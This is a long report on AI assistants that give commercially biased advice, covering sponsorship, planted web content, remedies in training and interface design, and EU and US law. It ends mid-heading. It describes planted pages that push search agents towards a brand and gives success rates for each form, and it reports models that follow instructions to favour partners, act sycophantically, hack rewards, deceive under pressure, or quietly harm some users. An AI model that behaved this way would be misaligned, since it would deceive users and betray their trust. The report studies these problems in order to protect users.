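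Commissions on purchases made inside an assistant would give its provider a different incentive from advertising, because the provider would earn them only when the user buys, whereas advertisers typically pay for attention.

A personal agent that shops for a user does more than advise, and the user may see only the finished purchase. Advertisers have begun to aim ads directly at these agents. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that deliver ads to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The agent receives the "Sponsored" label on such an ad, but the user sees the label only if the agent passes it on.

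### Planted web content

An outsider can bias an assistant's advice without access to the system itself. Many assistants search the web before they answer, so a seller can publish pages that praise its product and hope that the assistant repeats the praise. The seller then benefits from the user's trust in the assistant, even if the company that runs the assistant has no conflict of interest.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of the top search results with invented pages promoting a particular brand, then counted how often the final answer recommended it. On average, the models recommended the brand in 13.4% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%.

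The most successful attacks looked like ordinary evidence:

| Planted content | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page's code | 0.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| An institutional page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

Attacks succeeded more often when more distinct sources supported the brand, while repeating the same source made no difference. People also trust a claim more when several sources support it, and they are normally right to. But a seller can invent three sources almost as easily as one. A user who consults a second assistant may then get the same planted recommendation and mistake it for independent confirmation.

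An overly suspicious assistant can also harm users by dismissing good products as fakes. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a genuine software platform in 8 of 10 cases in which nobody had planted anything.

The percentages also apply only when the seller's pages are already in the top results. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often sellers manage this on the real web. If a seller managed it for one relevant search in a hundred (an invented figure), an average success rate of 13.4% would mean one corrupted answer in about 750 relevant searches.

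### Missing evidence of financial loss

None of these studies measures how often people have lost money because a commercial assistant steered them towards a worse product, or how much they have lost. The fund experiment shows that such losses are possible, and the tests of sponsorship show that many models would steer users this way.

The closest available figures concern advice with no hidden objective. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) estimates that following general-purpose AI models could cost investors as much as £42,000 in returns over two decades on each £100,000 invested. The estimate is based on the portfolios that the models recommended, most of which were more cautious than those of professional advisers. Human advisers' fees would have consumed much of the difference in returns. The investment writer Robin Powell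 reports that accountants have seen clients lose money after following AI investment advice, but these anecdotes do not show how common the losses are or whether anyone profited from the advice.

Some users in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied also reported losing money after acting on false beliefs. These losses followed from Claude agreeing with the users, not from a sales pitch, and the researchers did not total them.

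To measure how much users lose when an assistant steers their purchases, researchers would need to know what it recommended, what else was available and what the users bought. They would then need to compare those purchases with those of similar people who shopped without the assistant. The companies that run the assistants hold much of this information.

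## Which design measures protect users?

Developers can change what a system is rewarded for in training, test it before release, or change what people see while they take its advice. The largest measured benefit so far comes from an interface that labels manipulative tactics during a conversation. It reduced a chatbot's effect on people's beliefs by 78%, but the labels came from the chatbot's own plans, which an ordinary interface cannot read. Training measures could remove the problem earlier, but much of the evidence for them comes from simulations, and they do little against a company that wants its assistant to make sales.

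### Penalising changes in what users want

Carroll and colleagues simulated recommender systems and found that training on long-term engagement rewarded them for shifting users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. They also tested a remedy. Before releasing a new recommender, its developer uses records of past choices to train a model that predicts how the recommender would change users' preferences. Training then penalises the recommender if those changes differ from ones the developer considers safe, such as no change or the changes that random recommendations would produce.

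The penalty depends on a gap. Users value the items they choose by the preferences they have at the time, and the developer estimates how much they would have valued the same items under the safe standard. With users' initial preferences as the standard, the simulation gave these results:

| Recommender | Engagement | Same choices judged by initial preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | 7.57 |
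| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 3.72 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | −0.93 |

Subtracting half the gap from engagement, as a simplified penalty, changes the ranking. The ordinary long-term recommender scores 7.49 − 3.79 = 3.70, and the penalised one scores 5.28 + 0.47 = 5.75. Training on this score would favour the penalised recommender, which serves users' original tastes.

Penalizing a recommender for moving users away from their initial preferences results in 30% less engagement than the ordinary long-term recommender achieves, which a company that earns money from engagement may not accept. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe changes will be complete, so the penalty will sometimes fall on harmless ones. For example, someone who discovers jazz through a music service and is glad of it has still moved away from their initial preferences. Applying the penalty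 to a chatbot is harder still because many conversations contain no record of what the user wanted at the start.

### Removing the reward for influencing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid having to decide which preferences are good. They call part of a system's surroundings, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their method gives the system credit only for effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. The developer calculates the reward as if the user's preferences had developed the way they would have after some default action.

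Suppose, with invented numbers, that a website shows a user one post today and ten more later. A calm post has a 50% chance of a click and leaves the user's preferences alone, so each later post has a 40% chance. An inflammatory post has only a 30% chance of a click but raises the later chances to 60%. The expected numbers of clicks are

calm post: 0.5 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.5

inflammatory post: 0.3 + 10 × 0.6 = 6.3.

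Ordinary training favours the inflammatory post. With the calm post as the default action, the path-specific method counts the later clicks at 40% for both posts. The inflammatory post then scores 0.3 + 4 = 4.3, which is lower than the calm post's score.

But if the inflammatory post had a 70% chance of an immediate click, it would score 4.7 and the system would show it anyway. The user's preferences would change just as much as before, but as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for things that are robust against such accidental influence, and note that proving this robustness is an open problem. They also show that, beyond a single time step, experiments generally cannot identify the effects the method needs. A developer would have to rely on a model of how users change, and that model may be wrong.

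Advice is a harder case because an adviser is supposed to change what people believe. If a developer treated all of a traveller's beliefs as delicate, a flight assistant would get no credit for explaining the baggage fees. If the developer protected only the traveller's preferences, the assistant could still earn bookings by falsely warning that the fare was about to rise. The method seems better suited to a feed of posts than to a conversation about facts.

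### Rewarding later results instead of approval

Training language models for approval rewards them for pleasing the user at the moment of rating. *RLHS* (2025) simulates the consequences of the advice before collecting feedback, using language models in place of human raters. Compared with training on immediate feedback, this produced lower immediate satisfaction but higher ratings in hindsight, less regret and more real benefit to the user.

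Evidence from people supports the idea of waiting. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes a month-long trial by the UK's AI Security Institute in which 3,500 people talked to chatbots that encouraged companionship to different degrees. Over time, people sought more of this companionship but enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

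Hindsight helps only if it includes the information needed to judge the advice. A traveller who overpaid because of a false warning may still be happy after the flight, so the simulation would also have to reveal the cheaper fare. A simulation that ends after a week cannot show how a pension fund's fees add up over 30 years.

Developers can also correct the reward models, which don't always predict human approval accurately. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined how these models respond to features such as excessive agreement, padding and vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. The paper proposes adding pairs of contrasting examples to the training data to teach the models to score such answers lower.

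*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making false agreement more common. This change amounts to a penalty on answers that endorse the user's mistaken belief. If a tenth of a model's answers did so before training, the penalty would keep that share from rising but would not by itself lower it. To apply the penalty, the developer must also know when the user is mistaken, which is easier to establish for a historical date than for a quarrel with a friend.

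A system can also get around fixed penalties by finding a new trick that nobody has thought to penalise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps adding penalties during training. A language model regularly reads the answers, looks for bad behaviour that the reward seems to encourage and writes a penalty for it, which a judge then applies to every answer. The researchers tested this on clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, its scores kept rising but results on outside tests eventually got worse. With the evolving penalties, training could continue for longer and ended with better results, including in conversations of several turns.

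Using a language model to penalise bad behaviour during training is probably the most practical of the training remedies, since nobody has to list the tricks in advance. It still depends on that model recognising the behaviour. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to harm 2% of users and advised almost everyone else properly. A reviewer who saw a small sample of its answers might find nothing to penalise.

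None of these remedies controls what a business tells the finished model to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low, and many sales pitches would fit that description.

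### Tests before release

Gausen lists five ways to test a system's influence. Developers can check whether it refuses manipulative requests, let it talk to simulated users, have experts try to make it misbehave, study conversations after release, or run randomised trials with people. The first two are the most common because developers can repeat them cheaply for every new model. These two tests record what the model does, but influence also depends on who the users are, how long they use the system and where it gives the advice.

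A refusal test can miss manipulation that nobody openly requests. A business that asks a model to "favour our partners" has not asked it to deceive anyone, and most models in the flight test complied with such a request. Counting manipulative cues in a model's answers measures its conduct more directly, but the number of cues did not reliably predict how much people changed in Google DeepMind's studies. The count also misses a chatbot that steers people away from a rival product by describing it accurately but dully.

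Simulated users let researchers observe whole conversations, but they may be easier or harder to persuade than people. Anthropic's test of influence campaigns is an example of this difficulty. A model had to run a campaign on simulated social media for several weeks, despite obstacles such as account bans, either to discourage people from voting for a candidate or to inflame social divisions. To measure the model's capabilities, Anthropic used a variant with less training against harmful behaviour. This variant scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 on one task and 28.5 on the other, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for the same kind of variant of Claude Opus 5.

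These scores fell in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. A model crosses that threshold if it can run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and can build and exploit people's trust. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, because the scores were too close to the maximum to separate strong models from stronger ones and because other copies of Claude had played the targets. The fully trained models refused both tasks. Their refusals are reassuring about election campaigns but are weak evidence about hotel recommendations, where the request looks harmless.

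Trials with people can show whether anyone changes their mind or behaviour, which the other tests do not. Akbulut and colleagues ran such trials on Gemini 3 Pro, and Google published some of the results in the model card, the document that accompanies a release. Google DeepMind (2026) has also added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, to track models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour.

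Trials are slow, and a single session misses effects that build up over months. Their results also apply only to the model as tested. The AI Security Institute found that further training could make small, openly available models as persuasive as the leading ones, so a later owner may be able to make a low-scoring model more persuasive after release.

Instructions can also affect how willing a model is to manipulate or deceive. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that when Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.6 to single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal, the model was more willing in some test environments to manipulate or deceive other participants than earlier models from Anthropic and other developers.

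Knowing how often an assistant recommends a worse option when its provider gains from it would help people who take its advice more than any of these thresholds. Wu and colleagues' flight test shows that this takes little effort to measure. A company could run the same test with its own products and the instructions it actually gives the assistant, then repeat it whenever either changes.

### Labels during the conversation

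Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether an interface can protect people while a chatbot tries to manipulate them. Each of the 488 participants chose a topic they were fairly unsure about, such as managing money, and exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as nudging them towards risky financial decisions. The researchers adapted it from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which had measured how such conversations change beliefs.

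About half the participants saw an ordinary chat window, and the others used DISARM. After the third reply, a notice warned DISARM users that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explained the labels. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the tactic, how it might work on the reader and the motive it might serve. A summary tracked the whole conversation.

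Everyone rated a statement from 0 to 100 beforehand and again afterwards. Ratings moved towards the chatbot's aim by 15.3 points in the ordinary group and 3.3 points in the DISARM group. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a plausible range from 7.9 to 16.3.

This effect is much clearer than that of disclosure in the investment and book experiments. Part of it may come from people's reluctance to admit they were manipulated when they had just read several warnings about manipulation. Also, the study measured a belief rather than a purchase. DISARM also reduced people's stated intention to act on the advice, but it lowered their opinion of the chatbot's ethics considerably more.

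DISARM users often pushed back, but they rarely accused the chatbot of manipulation. They disputed what it said in 28.4% of their messages and tried to redirect it in 24.0%, for example by asking for something more specific or refusing a suggestion. They challenged its motives in only 4.6%, and carried on with the conversation in 40.5%. Users who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards its aim, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

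The main obstacle to using DISARM outside the laboratory is identifying the tactics in a chatbot's replies. The researchers made the chatbot plan each reply before writing it and took the labels from that plan, which a provider that wanted to mislead its customers would be unlikely to share. They had first tried labelling the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and a language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs at all. This weak agreement also casts some doubt on automatic counts of manipulative cues, though a classifier built for the purpose might do better.

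Smith and colleagues did not test DISARM on an honest chatbot, so they cannot say whether users would also reject good advice. The fund experiment gives an idea of what that could cost. Suppose warnings had reduced both the benefit of the chatbot's good advice (23.6 percentage points) and the harm of its bad advice (29.3 points) by 78%:

| How often the chatbot promotes the better fund | Effect on correct choices without warnings | With warnings |
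|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | +13.0 points | +2.9 points |
| 20% of the time | −18.7 points | −4.1 points |

With a mostly honest adviser, such indiscriminate warnings would do more harm than good. Warnings help only if they make people distrust the bad advice and not the good, which again depends on accurate labels. They may also reduce trust in AI more widely. By the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the manipulation, both groups trusted AI less in general, and DISARM users lost more of their belief that AI assistants have their users' interests at heart.

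People may also stop reading warnings. Most of the 12 early testers interviewed ignored a panel that listed every tactic, and some expected repeated warnings to become a burden. The researchers removed the panel and kept only one compulsory notice. They tested the remaining parts together, so a single plain warning might have produced much of the effect.

### Asking first, slowing down and arguing both sides

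Other measures do not depend on detecting manipulation, such as asking users for their own view before giving advice so that they can compare the two. Many of the experiments on biased advice did this, and the advice still swayed people. Investors in Musso and Kappes's experiments made a provisional decision first, and many analysts in Anthropic's trial had taken a side before the agent changed their minds. Asking first is clearly not enough alone, but it may still help, because these studies had no comparison group that skipped this step.

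A delay, or a prompt to think before the advice appears, gives users time to notice a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues describe a limit of this kind of protection in computer security. Making someone type out a command before deleting their files prevents accidents, but it doesn't stop an intruder, who can type it too. Similarly, a pause may help a user catch an honest error, but a persuasive false argument can still mislead them afterwards. A pause could also be dangerous in an emergency.

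An agent that made the best case for both options would have suited the analysts in Anthropic's trial, whose agent argued for only one. Users seldom ask for another perspective. Even with DISARM's warnings, they did so in only 5.5% of messages. Developers could train models to offer one. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards a political answer with 4 points for balance, 2 for a slight slant and 1 for a strong one, and scores helpfulness separately so that an empty answer doesn't get the highest reward.

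Presenting both options equally persuasively is a poor goal when one is worse. If equally good pitches for the two funds had cancelled each other out in the fund experiment, investors would have lost the whole benefit of a chatbot that promoted the better fund. A biased adviser could also argue the other side weakly, so a separate system would have to make that case.

That separate system could give a second opinion. Suppose two advisers each pick the better of two options 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree in 58% of cases, and when they agree they are right 84% of the time. In the other 42% they disagree, and the user learns that the question needs more work, which is useful but takes time. If the same sponsor has influenced both advisers, their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

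These measures are easier to build into a chat window than into a robot, which may have no screen for a tag or a table. Andriella and colleagues distinguish between robots that adapt based on what they infer about a person and robots whose settings the person chooses. Chosen settings are more transparent, because the user knows what changed and why. But choosing them takes effort and puts people with little time or technical confidence at a disadvantage, and these may include some of the people who most need protection from a persuasive care robot.

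### The case for keeping disclosure

The evidence that ordinary disclosure protects users is weak. Telling investors about a bank's bonus made almost no difference to their choices, and labelling sponsored books produced a small drop that may have been due to chance. Disclosure can even backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

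DISARM's labels probably worked better because they were more specific and appeared beside the words they described. The task was also easier, since participants only had to keep their existing opinion to resist the chatbot. A traveller who has never seen the other fares has no earlier opinion to fall back on, and a warning to be careful doesn't indicate which fare to choose.

Disclosing sponsorship still makes sense because the experiments did not rule out a modest benefit and a label costs almost nothing. If the drop in the book experiment was real, a million customers would make about 57,000 fewer sponsored choices. People may also have a claim to know who is paying for the advice, whether or not it changes their decision, since concealment is part of what makes such influence a process harm.

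Besides informing users, disclosure helps journalists, researchers and competitors check whether an assistant favours the products it labels, which is hard to do without knowing which products those are. Reputation gives an adviser a reason to be honest only if someone is likely to discover its betrayals, and disclosure makes that more likely. A shopping agent that works for the user could also read the labels and automatically give the labelled recommendations less weight.

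A company might treat the label as permission to steer users, so disclosure should be added to the other measures, not replace them. It should also give users information they can act on, which "We may earn a commission" does not. A bank could instead tell a customer that it earns a bonus on Fund A and that, for the amount they plan to invest, Fund B will pay about 2% more. Neither the investment experiment nor the book experiment tested a disclosure that told people what following the advice would cost them.

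## What do law and standards require of AI advisers?

Several of the chatbots in the experiments would probably break existing law if a company used them on real customers. The clearest prohibitions are in older rules on consumer protection and financial advice. The European Union's AI Act also bans manipulation by AI, but only where significant harm is likely, so advice that costs each customer only a little money may not be covered.

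### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

- **Use:** a company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
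- **Distorted behaviour:** the technique aims to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or has that effect, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- **Significant harm:** the decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these conditions, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle their meaning. Manipulation can meet the conditions even if nobody intends it. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn reward in training on human feedback. A provider can defend itself by showing that the behaviour was incidental and that it had taken suitable precautions. The influence also doesn't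 have to be covert, since people may notice it and still be unable to resist it.

Suppose a European bank used the chatbot from the fund experiment to promote whichever fund earned the bank a bonus. The second condition would probably hold, because the chatbot had instructions to steer people subtly and hide its commitment to one fund. The Commission regards persuasion as lawful when the system is open about its objectives and gives people accurate, relevant information. The bank could reply that the Act accepts advertising as legitimate, and that a chatbot that quotes only true fees deceives nobody.

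The third condition is also likely to hold. In the experiment, bad advice led many investors to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission's idea of an informed decision includes knowing how the system might affect one's behaviour. A customer who doesn't know that the chatbot is promoting a fund lacks that knowledge, even if, as the bank could object, the customer saw both fees throughout and could compare them.

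Significant harm is much more doubtful, because the wrong fund cost the participants only pennies. With real savings, the loss depends on how much is invested and for how long. The table shows roughly what someone loses in a fund that charges half a percentage point more per year than an otherwise identical one.

| Final value in the cheaper fund | Loss after 1 year | Loss after 10 years | Loss after 30 years |
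|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | £10 | £98 | £280 |
| £20,000 | £100 | £980 | £2,800 |
| £200,000 | £1,000 | £9,800 | £28,000 |

The Act does not say which of these losses are significant. The Commission looks at how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm lasts or can be reversed. Losing £28,000 from a pension would probably count as significant, while losing £10 almost certainly would not. A regulator would not have to wait 30 years for the pension loss to occur, because the harm only needs to be reasonably likely.

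It is less clear whether the ban in Article 5(1)(a) covers a bank that costs a million customers £10 each. The Commission considers how many people are affected, but it also writes that the effect on each individual must always be significant. It wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. On that reading, the bank could take £10 million in total without breaking the ban.

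Health advice can reach the threshold more easily. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages people to exercise excessively without rest or water, much like the fitness assistant that Gabriel and colleagues imagined. The ban applies if a user could foreseeably suffer a heart attack and the provider has taken no precautions, even though the provider only wanted to promote a healthy lifestyle.

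### Exploiting vulnerable users

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system distorts the person's behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. But the system doesn't have to use a deceptive technique or impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so even a truthful recommendation could break the rule.

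The payday loans in the sponsorship tests resemble one of the European Commission's examples, an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who desperately need money. Being heavily in debt can count as a specific economic situation, and an expensive loan can seriously harm someone who already can't pay their bills. A lender's lawyers would probably argue about the word "exploit". An assistant plainly singles out people in trouble if it brings up the loan because a customer has mentioned unpaid rent, but not if it offers the same loan to everyone who asks for credit.

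Loneliness is not on the list in Article 5(1)(b), because the Commission regards it as something anyone can experience. A companion chatbot that sells things to lonely people could break Article 5(1)(a), but it would not break Article 5(1)(b) unless the users were also, for example, children or disabled.

The Act treats the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models separately. They can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. Under the code, developers must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This description fits an election campaign better than a slanted fund recommendation. The code also applies to the company that develops the model,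 but in the fund example the bank decides what to promote.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has generally required companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system. Greubel and colleagues point out that this disclosure does not show users whose interests the system serves, and that personalised investment advice is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which carry stricter duties.

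### Consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken. It sets no threshold of significant harm, so a loss of £10 can be enough, and an authority doesn't have to prove that any particular customer changed their mind. The directive also covers traders outside the EU if they target consumers in the EU.

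Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which the European Commission cites in its guidelines, make it harder for a company to defend slanted advice. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the court found that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. That ruling could cover the chatbot in the book experiment, which steered readers mostly without making false claims. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the court accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, so a company can't simply argue that a sensible customer would have checked the advice.

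The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair. One is presenting search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. This may well cover an assistant that lists a sponsored flight first, although a company could argue that a conversation is not a list of search results. Another rule requires reviews to be genuine, and Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* applies it to chatbots that help people search for products. A seller that plants invented reviews for an assistant to repeat would break the rule too.

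But the directive protects only consumers. It would not help a hospital whose physicians use a biased assistant, or a farming cooperative whose analysts use one. The AI Act also protects people at work if the harm is significant.

### Financial advice

The rules on investment advice apply most directly to the fund chatbot. The EU's main law on the subject is the MiFID II directive. Greubel and colleagues explain that a chatbot that recommends a particular fund based on a customer's circumstances would generally be giving investment advice. The bank must then act in the customer's best interests, manage its conflicts of interest, and consider whether an equivalent product would suit the customer as well. ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, said in a 2024 statement that a firm's management is responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

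MiFID II also prohibits banks from giving staff an incentive to recommend one product when another would suit the customer better. Instructing a chatbot to promote a fund has the same effect as such an incentive. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a comparable limit applies to these instructions.

A chatbot that recommends only a service provider, and no particular fund, may not be giving investment advice, so it may fall outside these rules. The participants in the experiment chose between two fund providers, so a bank that closely copied the experiment's design might avoid the duties most relevant to its conduct.

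In the United States, the rules depend on what kind of firm gives the advice. Registered investment advisers owe their clients fiduciary duties, which means they must put the client's interests first. Brokers who recommend securities to ordinary customers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which requires them to consider costs and reasonably available alternatives. Disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough to satisfy it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises both, has addressed almost exactly the situation in the fund experiment, stating that recommending the more expensive of two products is not in a customer's best interest if everything else is equal.

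A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot may be neither an adviser nor a broker. Someone who asks such a chatbot where to put their savings could then have less protection than a bank's customer who asks the same question.

### Deceptive practices in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive practices in most industries, though not against banks. Under a 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Leaving something out can also be deceptive, so a company risks FTC action if its shopping assistant hides a commission, even if everything the assistant writes is true.

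The FTC can also act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the agency accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. It could therefore treat a million losses of $10 as a substantial injury, while the AI Act's ban on manipulation probably doesn't allow small losses to be added up in this way.

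Some states have written rules for particular kinds of chatbots. A 2025 Utah law lets a mental health chatbot promote a product in conversation only if it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. Mental health chatbots are a sensible place to start, because people in distress may be poor at judging a sales pitch. However, the rule relies on disclosure, and labels barely changed people's choices in the book experiment.

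### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive on unfair practices with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a single regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states and keep the existing prohibitions. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate it before it can become law. As drafted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln* ("Digital rules"), report a timetable under which it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

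Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU already has such a rule for online platforms, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the new one would cover every trader with an online interface. For widespread infringements, the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A chat window is clearly an interface, but a company might argue that the rule covers only buttons and layout, not what its chatbot says to persuade people.

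The proposal would also clarify which decisions the law protects. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out that these would include continuing to use a service. An authority could then act against a chatbot that manipulates people into talking to it for longer, even if they never buy anything.

Two further articles concern software that can conclude contracts for consumers. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* ("The European Commission has presented its draft Digital Fairness Act"), describes three settings from which users would have to choose when they first use such an agent:

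- They confirm every contract.
- They confirm only certain contracts, for example those above a maximum price.
- They let the agent conclude contracts by itself.

Users could change the setting at any time. The agent would have to state the price and the seller's identity before asking for confirmation. Traders would also have to give consumers information meant to stop shopping agents from becoming "double agents" that serve someone other than the user.

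Confirming a purchase gives users control, but the experiments suggest it does little against biased advice. Investors in the fund experiment made the final choice themselves, and most still followed bad advice. A traveller can't tell from a flight's price and airline that a cheaper flight exists. The rules on agents also would not apply to an assistant that recommends products but can't buy them.

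In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but thinks it leaves too much to users. She cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year. That estimate includes the value of lost time and covers everything from subscriptions to computer games, so it does not show how much biased AI advice costs.

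Industry groups object that the Digital Fairness Act is unnecessary. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital Fairness Act* (2025) argues that the general principles of existing consumer law already cover deception and manipulative design, and calls for better enforcement. Peters (2026) makes a similar complaint for another trade association in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*. Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs (SVRV) replies in *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that enforcement can only be as good as the rules, and that authorities struggle with rules whose scope is unclear.

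The industry groups have a point about biased advice, because the 2005 directive probably already prohibits an assistant from hiding a commission and slanting its comparison. A new law would help mainly if it spared authorities years of argument over whether general principles apply to a conversation. The current draft does that better for agents that buy than for assistants that advise.

### Standards for robots

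The AI Act applies to robots that run on AI systems, and two of the European Commission's examples of banned exploitation involve such robots. One is a toy that praises children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture. The other is a care robot that makes older people do things against their will and seriously damages their mental health. Both fall under the ban because the harm is severe. A care robot that persuades its owner to buy overpriced vitamins would more likely fall under consumer law.

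Guidance written specifically for robots is stricter but has less force. In 2010, experts convened by two UK research councils drew up five principles of robotics, which were never law. One principle is that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that it should be obvious that a robot is a machine. This was mainly a response to robots that seem to have feelings. Even when a robot is obviously a machine, its designers can still hide who pays for its recommendations.

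The British standard BS 8611, first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, is a guide to the ethical design of robots. It treats deception as an ethical hazard, which designers should identify and reduce as they would a physical hazard such as an exposed wire. The standard is voluntary, though a buyer such as a hospital could require compliance as a condition of purchase.

The engineering association IEEE started a project called P7008 to write a standard for nudging by robots and other autonomous systems. Its definition of a nudge includes open and hidden suggestions meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. That would cover the robot that urged students to keep pumping balloons, as well as one that steers customers towards a sponsor. A finished standard would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

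### A duty of loyalty

Some proposals would extend the duties of financial advisers to other kinds of advice. A duty of loyalty would require an AI adviser to put the user's interests before those of its provider. The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* includes a principle on conflicts of interest among its principles for digital assistants. DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) suggests using consumer law instead. Traders already have a duty of professional diligence, and the proposal would state explicitly that exploiting people's vulnerability online breaches that duty.

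A strict duty would forbid the provider from having any stake in the user's choice. Under a milder duty, similar to Regulation Best Interest, a travel website could keep its commissions, but its assistant could not recommend the more expensive of two otherwise identical flights. The milder duty seems more practical because nearly every shop has a stake in what its customers buy.

Even the milder duty is hard to apply when products differ in quality or taste, because no judge can say which novel a reader should have chosen. Greubel and colleagues therefore propose a narrow rule for finance. If two available products offer equivalent benefits, but one never pays more than the other and sometimes pays less, the firm should not recommend that one unless the firm documents a fact about the customer that reverses the ranking. A computer can check this before the customer sees the advice. For the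 two funds in the experiment, it only has to apply each fund's fees to the customer's payment. A firm could avoid the rule by adding a trivial benefit to the worse fund, so a regulator would have to decide which benefits count.

The most serious objection to a duty of loyalty is that companies afraid of lawsuits might withdraw useful advice. The results of the fund experiment allow a rough comparison of the duty's benefit and harm. Suppose a biased chatbot promotes the better fund 20% of the time and a good one 90% of the time. Compared with no advice, the biased chatbot leads to 187 fewer correct choices per 1,000 customers, and the good one to 183 more. Turning a biased chatbot into a good one therefore adds 370 correct choices per 1,000 customers, while withdrawing a good one loses 183. If all the chatbots have equally many customers, the duty does more good than harm as long as no more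 than two good chatbots are withdrawn for every biased one corrected.

A milder duty should close fewer of them, since a company would break it only by recommending a clearly worse option. Regulators could also protect companies from liability for honest mistakes if the companies had tested their assistant and kept records.

### Audits and commissions

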